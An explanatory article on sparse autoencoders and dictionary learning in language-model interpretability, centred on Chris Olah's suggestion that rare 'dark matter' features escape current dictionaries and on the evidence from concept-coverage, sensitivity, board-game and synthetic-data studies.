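# Rare features and the "dark matter" of neural networks: what dictionary learning may be missing

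## What are features, and how does dictionary learning find them?

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe data as sums of a few elements from a large set, the dictionary. Researchers use it to break a large language model's internal activity into parts, called features, that a person can understand one at a time. In July 2024, Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic suggested that most of a model's features may be too rare for dictionary learning to find, and called them a kind of dark matter. His suggestion is based on a theory of how neural networks store information and on how one tool, the sparse autoencoder, works.

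### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of numbers long, called the activation. The activation is a vector, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

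Reading an activation one number at a time rarely helps. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a small model in which a single neuron (one entry of the list) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The linear representation hypothesis looks for meaning in directions instead. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is approximately a sum:

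x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the given token, which is zero for most features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a well-known example from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is near the one for "queen".

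A feature can be hard to compute under this hypothesis. A network may need many nonlinear steps to work out that a sentence is sarcastic, but the hypothesis requires only that features add up linearly in the activation. Elhage and colleagues argue that we should expect this format because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in a single step. Some features may need several dimensions rather than one direction, but basic dictionary learning ignores this possibility.

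### Superposition

An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If features had to be at right angles, a model with a few thousand dimensions could hold only a few thousand features. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the idea with five features in a plane, their directions 72 degrees apart as in a regular pentagon. To read a feature, one projects the activation onto its direction. In the table below, every feature present has strength 1. The second row is Levine's example, and the other rows follow from the same geometry.

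| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When feature 1 is present alone, its own reading is correct, but its two neighbors have false readings of 0.31, called interference. Subtracting a little from every reading and then setting negative numbers to zero (an operation called ReLU) removes this interference. When features 1 and 2 are present together, the readings are too high but still indicate the right pair. Reading fails in the third row because the two arrows add up to one that lies exactly along direction 2. The activation is then identical to one in which feature 2 alone is present at strength 0.62, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart.

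Superposition helps a network only if its features are rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

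An even smaller example shows that rare features can share a dimension with little error. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, put two independent features in a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions, each present with probability p. Reading them with a ReLU gives an error only when both are present, which happens with probability p². If each feature appears on one token in a thousand, the error occurs on one token in a million.

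Real models have many more dimensions than the two of a plane. Levine explains that, for any tolerance ε, the number of directions that overlap pairwise by no more than ε grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A few thousand dimensions could therefore hold millions of features, though this does not establish that language models contain that many. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

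### Sparse means rarely active

In this literature, a feature is "sparse" if it is rarely active. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, so a feature representing him would be sparse. Because each feature is rare, only a small fraction of features are active on any one token.

The frequency of a feature is the share of tokens on which it is active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the text that Bricken and colleagues used for training, or about one in 770. A feature for a small village might have a frequency of one in a million, or about once in several long novels. It would be active about ten times in a sample of ten million tokens, and about 8,000 times in the eight billion activations on which Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries.

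### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning has to infer both the directions of features and their strengths from activations alone. If the directions were known, finding the strengths would be a solved problem. Results from compressed sensing, which Levine summarizes, show that for suitably random directions, one can exactly recover s active features out of m when the number of dimensions is roughly s × log(m/s), up to a constant factor. For 100 active features out of ten million, that expression is about 1,150.

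The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an approximate way of doing this that scales to very large datasets. It is a small network with two layers, which researchers train separately on a large collection of activations from the model under study. Its first layer, the encoder, computes a value zᵢ for each of its units, which are called latents:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The vector eᵢ and the number bᵢ are adjustable parameters. The second layer, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its value, together with a constant vector c:

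x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The result x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and the directions dᵢ are now the SAE's estimates. Training adjusts all the parameters to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, include the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every value and lengthening every direction. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, and gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

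The substitute makes the SAE underestimate every feature's strength and drop the weakest features altogether. Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength v, and the SAE has its direction exactly right. If the SAE assigns it strength z, the loss is (v − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = v − λ/2, or at zero if v is below λ/2. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) called the underestimate shrinkage and designed an SAE that largely avoids it. Later designs control sparsity in other ways.

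### One token, step by step

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. When Claude 3 Sonnet processes the token "Bridge" in a sentence about seeing the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset, it computes an activation x at that layer. The encoder of the largest SAE computes 33,554,432 weighted sums of x, one per latent, and ReLU sets nearly all of them to zero. Fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token. In a passage like this, one of the active latents responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adds up the results. The difference between this sum and x is the reconstruction error.

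The same pass can be worked through with numbers for the pentagon, using an SAE whose five latents have the correct directions. Each eᵢ is 1.45 times dᵢ, each bᵢ is −0.45, and the constant c is omitted. For an activation with feature 1 alone, latent 1 is 1.45 × 1.00 − 0.45 = 1, the other four latents are zero, and the reconstruction is exact. For the activation with features 1 and 3, only latent 2 is active, at about 0.45. The reconstruction still accounts for about 92% of the squared length of x, even though latent 2 stands for a feature that is absent.

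### Measuring a dictionary

The width of an SAE is its number of latents. Researchers choose the width without knowing how many features the network has. Templeton and colleagues used widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million.

Templeton and colleagues count a latent as dead if it stays at zero over a sample of ten million tokens, and as alive otherwise. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which covers SAEs trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, uses the same threshold. On Claude 3 Sonnet, roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead at the three widths, which left about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million alive. This test can count useful latents as dead when the features they track are rare. If something occurs once in 100 million tokens, scattered at random, a latent that correctly tracks it has about a 90% chance of staying at zero through the sample.

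L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which equals the sum of all the latents' frequencies. Dividing it by the number of living latents gives their average frequency. The widest of these SAEs has an L0 below 300 and 11.7 million living latents, so on average each living latent fires on at most about one token in 39,000.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how much the reconstruction leaves out. It is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means no better than always guessing the mean. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU was at most 0.35.

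The other measure tests the effect on the model. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer by its reconstruction, let the remaining layers continue from there, and record how much the model's prediction loss rises. (The loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that in fact comes next.) Rajamanoharan and colleagues express the result as "loss recovered":

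1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The denominator of loss recovered is the rise in loss from replacing the activation with zeros. If the loss is 2.0 originally, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros, the loss recovered is 97.5%. Some researchers use the average activation instead of zeros, which usually raises the loss less. If it raised the loss only to 3.0, the same SAE would score 80%. The plain rise in loss from the reconstruction, 0.2 here, is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on this choice.

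FVU and the loss test can disagree. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE used 593 latents for a direction with very high variance, although altering that direction after the first token of a text barely changed the model's output. Both measures are averages over tokens, so what happens on one token in a million hardly changes them.

### Concepts, features and latents

The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues use it for the units of the SAE. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) does too, and reserves "concept" for a characteristic of a text that can be described in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues call the units "latents" because the method only aims to match them to the network's features.

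A concept is something people have a name for, such as Arabic script or a London borough. A feature is a property that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues found features hard to define. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, since it would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that humans understand is too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure nobody has described. They settled on a loose definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. A latent is a unit of one particular sparse autoencoder (SAE), and a second SAE may have different latents.

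Concepts, features and latents often don't correspond one to one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, and 81% of the tokens on which it fired were in that script. But it missed some instances of the prefix "al-", where another latent fired instead, and at least two more latents also responded to Arabic script. We can't infer from the number of latents how many features the network has for Arabic script.

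A good reconstruction does not guarantee that latents match features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance, but their latents came close to only 3 of the directions. A third design recovered 99.9% of them, so the data did not make recovery impossible.

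A network may also lack a feature for a concept that matters to people. Shi and colleagues discuss a model trained on transcripts of chess games. Other researchers examined this model with probes, which are simple classifiers, each trained on labeled activations to detect one named concept. The probes fell short of the researchers' standard of accuracy on 6 of 15 chess strategy concepts, and the SAEs did worst on the same concepts. When an SAE has no latent for a concept, the dictionary may have missed a feature, or the network may never have represented the concept.

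## What does the "dark matter" analogy claim?

Olah made his suggestion about rare features in "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a note of a few paragraphs in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The issue collects informal notes by the company's interpretability team. In a preface, the team asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

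### From neighborhoods to coffee shops

Olah begins with an SAE that "resolved 13 million features". This is probably Claude 3 Sonnet's widest SAE, which had about 12 million living latents according to Templeton and colleagues. The team found latents for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods. But Claude also knew about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about street intersections.

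Olah presumes that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If the model has a feature for each of them, it has at least a hundred features for every neighborhood feature in the dictionary. He concludes that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, and probably more. For a dictionary of 13 million features, that means at least 1.3 billion.

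These features would also be rarer. If a neighborhood comes up once in ten million tokens, and a hundred places within it share those mentions equally, each place comes up about once in a billion tokens.

The San Francisco latents that Templeton and colleagues describe fit this estimate. Their narrowest SAE has one latent for San Francisco, the next has two, and the widest has eleven more specific ones. The number of living latents grew by almost the same factor, about twelve, from the narrowest SAE to the widest. If both kept growing in proportion, a dictionary with latents for a thousand places in San Francisco would need about a billion living latents. This extrapolation is weak, though, because it relies on only three numbers about one city.

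The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a model has a feature for every place it knows about. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could specify New York City by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York State. Similarly, a model might represent a coffee shop by combining features for coffee shops, the neighborhood and the words in the shop's name. Street intersections are an even clearer example, because a thousand streets form almost 500,000 pairs, and a network that combines two street features needs no separate feature for any pair.

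Combinations are less useful when the model has to recall a fact about one particular shop, such as who owns it. The next layer takes weighted sums, so the contributions from "coffee shop" and the neighborhood would favor answers that suit either one in general. The network has to recognize the combination somewhere, and a feature for that shop could do this. That feature might be in a different layer from the one the SAE covers.

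Templeton and colleagues also thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They had no estimate of the total, and they were unsure whether "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem. Olah co-wrote the paper, so it doesn't independently confirm his argument.

### People and memorized text

A similar argument applies to people. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Albert Einstein, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin. Claude can identify Chris Olah, but Olah writes that the team is a long way from extracting a feature for him. People with a modest public presence each appear in far less text than Einstein, and there are far more of them. Here too, a model might not have a dedicated feature for each person, since features for AI researchers, Anthropic and the name "Chris" could together identify Olah.

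Olah's other example is the possibility of "memorization features", since language models can recite some passages that they saw in training. He refers to Bricken and colleagues' finding that, in their small model, the standard software license phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE" activated a series of latents one after another. Together, these latents seemed to have memorized part of the phrase. Bricken and colleagues saw this only in their wider dictionaries.

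That phrase appears at the top of many open-source files, so its latents are more common than any that would track a passage from a single book. If a model stores many passages this way, it could have many memorization features, each extremely rare. They would also be hard to look for, because researchers cannot list them in advance as they can the streets of a city.

### How far the claims go

Olah writes that neural networks may have exceptionally rare features and that these may be the vast majority of all features, although he considers them less important because they are uncommon. He adds that it may be "effectively impossible" to resolve features below some frequency without significant breakthroughs.

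The examples of coffee shops, people and memorized text are evidence only about how many rare features exist. Even if a network had billions of them, a good enough method could still find them. The claim that they are out of reach depends on how much harder features become to find as they get rarer. Templeton and colleagues found a close link between how often a concept appears in text and whether their dictionaries had a latent for it. Olah calls it a critical open question whether some variant of dictionary learning could be orders of magnitude more efficient. He writes that this "doesn't seem totally impossible" but is very uncertain.

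His remark about importance is also open to dispute. A feature that is active on one token in a billion matters little on average but could matter a great deal on that token. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) describe the concepts that SAEs struggle to capture as "rare, yet crucial" and give detecting deception as one use for rare features.

In another note in the same Anthropic update, Olah lists "missing features" among five hurdles that stand between current methods and a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. He says he would have named superposition as the most important problem a year earlier, but dictionary learning had since made significant progress on it. Olah thinks the five hurdles need not block one another the way superposition once blocked later work. Researchers could therefore work on other problems, and study parts of networks, while their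 dictionaries are still incomplete.

### The telescope and the footnote

Olah compares dictionary learning to a telescope and features to stars. The earliest dictionaries showed only the most important and common features, which are the brightest stars. Better methods reveal rarer features, which are the fainter stars. But a large part of the network may remain unobservable, and he calls this part "dark matter."

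In this analogy, brightness corresponds mainly to how often a feature is active. A rare feature can be as strong as a common one on the tokens where it is active. It is faint only because those tokens make up very little of a large sample of text. A larger telescope will show a faint star but not dark matter. Whether rare features are more like faint stars or dark matter depends on how much more efficient dictionary learning can become.

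Olah finds the analogy helpful for two reasons. It brings to mind a science in which some objects of study are inaccessible, and it suggests a research agenda of studying the invisible memorization features indirectly. He does not propose a particular method.

In a footnote, Olah limits the comparison to the original meaning of "dark matter", which was matter that astronomers could observe only through its influence. He leaves out the later consensus that dark matter is probably non-baryonic, meaning not made of protons and neutrons as atoms are. He considers interpretability much closer to the cosmology of the early 20th century than to that of the early 21st. On this reading, rare features could be directions in activation space, like the features that SAEs already find, and differ only in how often they are active.

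### How well does the comparison fit?

Astronomical dark matter outweighs ordinary matter, but rare features might contribute little to a network's activations even if they outnumber common ones. Their contribution depends on how steeply frequency falls from the most common feature to the rarest.

Suppose a network has 1.3 billion features, and a dictionary has resolved the 13 million most common. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law as a possible explanation for their results. Under this law, frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common feature is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. The share of all feature activity that comes from the missing 99% of features is then approximately

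ln(100) / (ln(1.3 billion) + 0.58) ≈ 4.6 / 21.6 ≈ 21%

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, simulate SAEs on features whose frequency follows a steeper law, proportional to 1/rank^1.5. Under that law, the same missing 99% would account for only about 0.02% of feature activity. If all features have similar strengths and their directions are nearly at right angles, these percentages are also roughly the shares of the activations' squared length. Michaud and colleagues say they do not know the true distribution of feature frequencies, so rare features could be the majority by number and contribute anything from a substantial minority of the total to almost nothing. They do not dominate in either example the way dark matter dominates by mass.

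The evidence also differs. Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravitational effect on the motion of whole galaxies, while Olah infers rare features from particular abilities, such as answering a question about a coffee shop. If Claude has a feature for that coffee shop, a researcher can probably activate it by writing a sentence about the shop. Astronomers have no comparable way to make dark matter visible. The analogy fits better for features that nobody has thought to look for, which would include many memorization features.

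### Missing features and reconstruction error

Later papers use "dark matter" in two senses. Muhamed and colleagues follow Olah in using it for rare features that SAEs miss, although they credit the coffee-shop example to Templeton and colleagues. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use it for the variance in activations that an SAE leaves unexplained. They study the reconstruction error, which anyone with the model and the SAE can compute for any token. Missing features are harder to study because researchers have to infer that they exist. Michaud and colleagues cite both Olah's note and the Engels paper when they refer to interpretability "dark matter".

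The two senses overlap because if a dictionary lacks a feature and cannot approximate it with other latents, the feature's contribution becomes part of the reconstruction error whenever the feature is active. Engels and colleagues treat absent features as one component of the error, alongside others that may have different causes.

A dictionary can still miss most features and have very little error. Michaud and colleagues model the average loss as a sum over features, with each feature's loss multiplied by its frequency. Missing a feature that is active on one token in a billion therefore adds almost nothing to the average. In the example with the steeper law, an SAE that perfectly reconstructed the 13 million common features and no others would lack 99% of the network's features, but its FVU would be below 0.001.

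The error can be even smaller if other latents capture part of what a missing feature represents. An SAE with latents for large non-capital cities and for New York State might reconstruct an activation about New York City quite well without a latent for the city itself. Searching for a latent that responds specifically to New York City would show that this latent is missing, but measuring the reconstruction error might not.

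An SAE can also have a large error when no features are missing. Suppose it has a latent with the correct direction for every feature, but shrinkage lowers every strength from 1 to 0.7. The reconstruction error is then 0.3 times the activation, so its squared length is 9% of the activation's. More latents would not help, because every feature already has one. Noise in the activations could also produce error unrelated to rarity, as could features with several dimensions.

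For these reasons, researchers cannot estimate the number of missing features from the FVU alone. The FVU of the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet is compatible with a few missing features or with billions. If a wider SAE has a lower FVU, it may have resolved rarer features or may only reconstruct the common ones more accurately. Even if researchers traced nearly all of the error to shrinkage and noise, a billion rare features could account for the remaining fraction of a percent.

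## What is the evidence that dictionaries miss many features?

Researchers have looked for missing features by listing concepts that a model seems to represent and searching the dictionary for a latent for each one. They do this because reconstruction error does not measure how many features a dictionary lacks. The best-known search, in Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet, is also the basis for a common estimate of how large a dictionary must be to cover rare concepts.

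### Searching for a concept's latent

Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. The explanation "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely counted, but one that mentioned Feynman only as an example of a mid-20th century physicist did not.

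Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and it could name tens of streets in many of them. But in their widest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found.

The 60% figure is rough because the method can err in both directions. It would miss a latent that ranked sixth on the last token, or one that Claude explained too vaguely. It could also count a borough as covered based on a latent for just one of its districts, since matching part of a concept was enough.

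### The frequency threshold

Templeton and colleagues then studied what determines whether a concept has a latent. They used 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose concepts with fairly unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies, and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

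Almost all the elements that appear frequently in the text had a latent, while those that appear rarely or never did not. Wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and coverage dropped off at a similar frequency in all four categories. The frequency at which a concept is 50% likely to have a latent was always slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of living latents in the SAE. In the widest SAE, N is about 11.7 million, so the threshold is slightly below one occurrence in 11.7 million tokens.

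Multiplying each concept's frequency by N makes the curves for the three SAEs approximately coincide in a single S-shape on a logarithmic scale. The chance that a concept has a latent therefore depends mainly on frequency × N, which the table below shows for concepts of three frequencies. When frequency × N is 1, a concept is slightly more likely than not to have a latent.

| Living latents (N) | Once in a million tokens | Once in 10 million | Once in a billion |
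|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 2.7 million | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| 11.7 million | 11.7 | 1.2 | 0.012 |

A town that comes up once in ten million tokens probably has no latent in the two narrower SAEs and has a somewhat better than even chance of one in the widest. For a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues expect that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion living latents, about 85 times as many as their widest SAE has. This estimate assumes that the pattern continues much further than anyone has checked, since they observed it while the number of living latents grew by a factor of about 11.

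The pattern has some theoretical support. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atoms". It proves that, under certain conditions on the data, a dictionary too small for all the atoms approximately recovers some of them. As the dictionary grows, it recovers more, starting with the most prevalent. If this were exactly true of Claude 3 Sonnet, coverage would drop suddenly at some frequency. The actual decline is gradual, possibly because the frequency counts contain errors or because features differ in strength as well as frequency.

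### What does the threshold depend on?

The frequency counts were crude. The researchers searched for each name with a space on either side, so the verb "lead" counted as the metal, while "copper" followed by a comma did not count. Latents also respond to more than English names. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on descriptions of the bridge in Korean and Russian. If the counts are half what they should be, the true threshold is twice as high, so "slightly" below 1/N is only a rough estimate. The comparison between SAEs is more reliable because all three use the same counts.

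A more serious problem is that the SAEs' training data was very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's own, so a word that is rare in one is rare in the other. The SAE may have had too few examples of a rare concept to form a latent, or the model may have had too few to form a feature. Templeton and colleagues say they can't tell how much each contributes.

The effect of width is some evidence that the SAE is at least partly responsible. All three SAEs use activations from the same layer of the same model, so if only the widest has a latent for some concept, the activations must have contained the relevant information. But this argument does not apply to concepts that the widest SAE also missed. A better test would change the SAE's training data while keeping the model fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats gaps in the training data as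 a separate cause of failure. It warns that one SAE may seem better designed than another only because its training data covered the tested concepts better.

A wider dictionary also has more chances to match a concept by luck. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested this on image models, using photographs that people had labeled with attributes such as the color of a bird's underside. As the width rose from 128 to 4,096, the matching score rose steadily even for untrained SAEs. Templeton and colleagues do not describe a comparable control. Luck would not obviously favor common concepts over rare ones, though, so it doesn't explain the link with frequency well. A rare attribute was hard to find in the bird photographs too. Very few of the birds have purple undersides, and the test for that attribute retrieved four images, none of which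 showed it.

### Knowledge without a dedicated feature

The argument from London boroughs assumes that if a model can name a borough, it has a feature for that borough. But a model could represent Islington by combining features for London boroughs and for north London, much as in Templeton and colleagues' New York City example. A dictionary with no Islington latent could then still have every feature that the model uses to represent the borough.

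A wider SAE could have an Islington latent even if the network has no separate Islington feature, because the sparsity penalty can favor latents for combinations of features. Suppose that two features have directions at right angles and are both present at strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each has a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single latent pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a value of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. When two features occur together often enough, a wide SAE can therefore reduce its loss by using a spare latent for the pair.

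Several latents together may identify a concept that no single latent identifies well. In the tests on bird photographs, groups of latents matched the labeled attributes better than single latents did for all four SAE designs. This suggests that some concepts that seem to be missing are spread across several latents.

However, groups of latents do not always recover everything. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared them with a linear classifier that used an image model's original representation. Both were tested on Imagenette, a dataset with ten classes of ordinary objects. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of instances detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The classifier scored about 0.998, while the best combinations of latents scored 0.897 for one SAE design and 0.752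 for another. The comparison favors the classifier, which had more help from the labels. If some of the gap is real, the SAEs lost information that is easy to read from the original representation. Rarity is unlikely to be the reason, because none of the ten classes is rare in the data.

### Do latents fire whenever their concept is present?

A dictionary can have a latent for a concept and still miss most instances of it. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson studied this in the July 2024 Anthropic update that also contains Olah's note. They distinguish specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires, from sensitivity, the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. Researchers usually check specificity by looking at text that activates a latent. Sensitivity is harder to measure because researchers have to find instances of the concept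 without using the latent.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text, each 128 tokens long, for their relevance to each of four concepts. They then checked whether the corresponding latent fired anywhere in the relevant snippets. The snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, included too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure that concept. The other three concepts were brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. In most snippets where one of these was present, its latent did not fire. For example, the brain sciences latent did not fire anywhere in a passage rated 10 out of 10 for relevance, about proteins that block the regrowth of nerve fibers. The tourist attractions latent did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat rated 9.

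Part of the explanation is that the names researchers give to latents are too broad. Turner and colleagues found a latent that fires very close to the word "brain", often in places where the brain sciences latent does not. Another latent, for the history of tourist attractions, fired in every snippet rated 9 or more for that concept but missed some with lower ratings. Several latents may therefore divide a concept among them, as the latents for Arabic script did in Bricken and colleagues' small model. But Turner and colleagues could not account for all the clear instances this way. They suggest that, in the worst case, the SAEs fail to capture the breadth of what the model knows about important topics, because of "dark matter" or some other fundamental problem.

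These three topics are far more common than the concepts near the threshold in the coverage study, so rarity is not the only reason SAEs miss features. The results also affect how to interpret the 60% figure for London boroughs, because a borough counts as covered if it has one suitable latent, even if that latent doesn't activate in most passages about the borough.

The August 2024 update from Anthropic describes a similar problem. A latent that seems to represent flowers may fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Either the latent does not match the concept precisely, or the researchers have misunderstood what it responds to.

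A later method doesn't require naming the concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 texts on which a latent fires, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts made the latent fire. They tested 2,061 latents from an SAE of width one million, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 1,347 were easy to interpret, and 82 of those (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new texts. The failures seem genuine, because people in a blind test rated 79% of the new texts that didn't make the latent fire as indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

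Most latents did well on this test, which suggests that overly broad names caused much of the trouble in the July 2024 study. However, average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues tried. A wider dictionary may have latents for more concepts while each latent covers its concept less reliably.

The test of Gemma 2 2B also left out rare latents. To be included, a latent had to fire on at least 15 pieces of text within two million tokens, or about once in 130,000 tokens. This requirement and a check that latents still fired on shortened examples together excluded 79% of latents in the widest SAEs. Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation between frequency and sensitivity (−0.06), but that result applies only to the latents that remained.

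*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) does include rare latents, and finds that they account for most of the unreliability. It studies TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. The main example is an SAE trained on GPT-2 that keeps 128 of its 12,288 latents. The paper attributes the problem to crowding at the cutoff, where many latents have values close to the 128th largest and a small change in the text can push one of them out of the top 128. Making the ranking more stable during training improved the sensitivity of rare latents, so at least some of their unreliability comes from the design of the SAE.

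### Board games

Models trained only on game records allow a more complete check, because researchers know the exact board position after every move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applied SAEs to one model trained on chess and another trained on Othello. It used activations from a layer where linear probes could accurately read many properties of the board, so the activations contained this information.

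Earlier work on an Othello model had looked for single latents that detect the state of one square. An Othello board has 64 squares, each black, white or empty, so there are 192 states to detect. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, the search found accurate latents for only 33 of them.

These states are not rare. Each square is always in one of its three states, so at least one of the three must hold at least a third of the time. That makes at least 64 common states, almost twice as many as the search found.

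Alternatively, the search may have used the wrong list of concepts. Templeton and colleagues recall an earlier debate about how an Othello model represents the board. Researchers first assumed it had features for black and white pieces, but it turned out to represent whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A latent for "the player about to move has a piece here" would match such a feature exactly but detect black pieces poorly, because the players alternate. A researcher searching for black pieces could then conclude that the dictionary missed a feature, even though it had resolved the one the model uses.

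For this reason, later work on board games used two measures. *Coverage* measures how well individual latents match a list of board properties. *Board reconstruction* measures how well one can recover the whole position from the latents together. An SAE that scores well on reconstruction but poorly on coverage has kept the information but organized it differently from the list. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared a newer SAE design with four older ones on the chess model and found no significant difference on either measure.

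### Artificial data

With artificial activations, researchers choose the features themselves, so they know which ones exist. They can also make some features rarer than others and see which ones an SAE recovers.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which SAEs failed even though they had exactly one latent for each true feature and the correct target for the number of active latents. SAEs can therefore fail even when the dictionary is large enough.

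Shi and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data in which a few features are common and most are rare. The SAEs explained up to 71% of the variance, but only 7 to 9% of the true directions had a closely matching latent. Nearly all of those directions were among the most common features. The coverage study found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) measured how an SAE divides its latents between common and rare features. They created 800 features in ten groups of 80. The groups' frequencies followed Zipf's law, so the most common group was ten times as frequent as the rarest. They trained an SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents that matched a group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, about 38 of the 80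 latents go to the most common group and only one or two to the rarest, a 25-fold difference. The SAE also recovered the features of common groups more accurately.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data that is more like a language model's activations. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are special cases of others, some tend to occur together, and the features' frequencies follow Zipf's law. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own.

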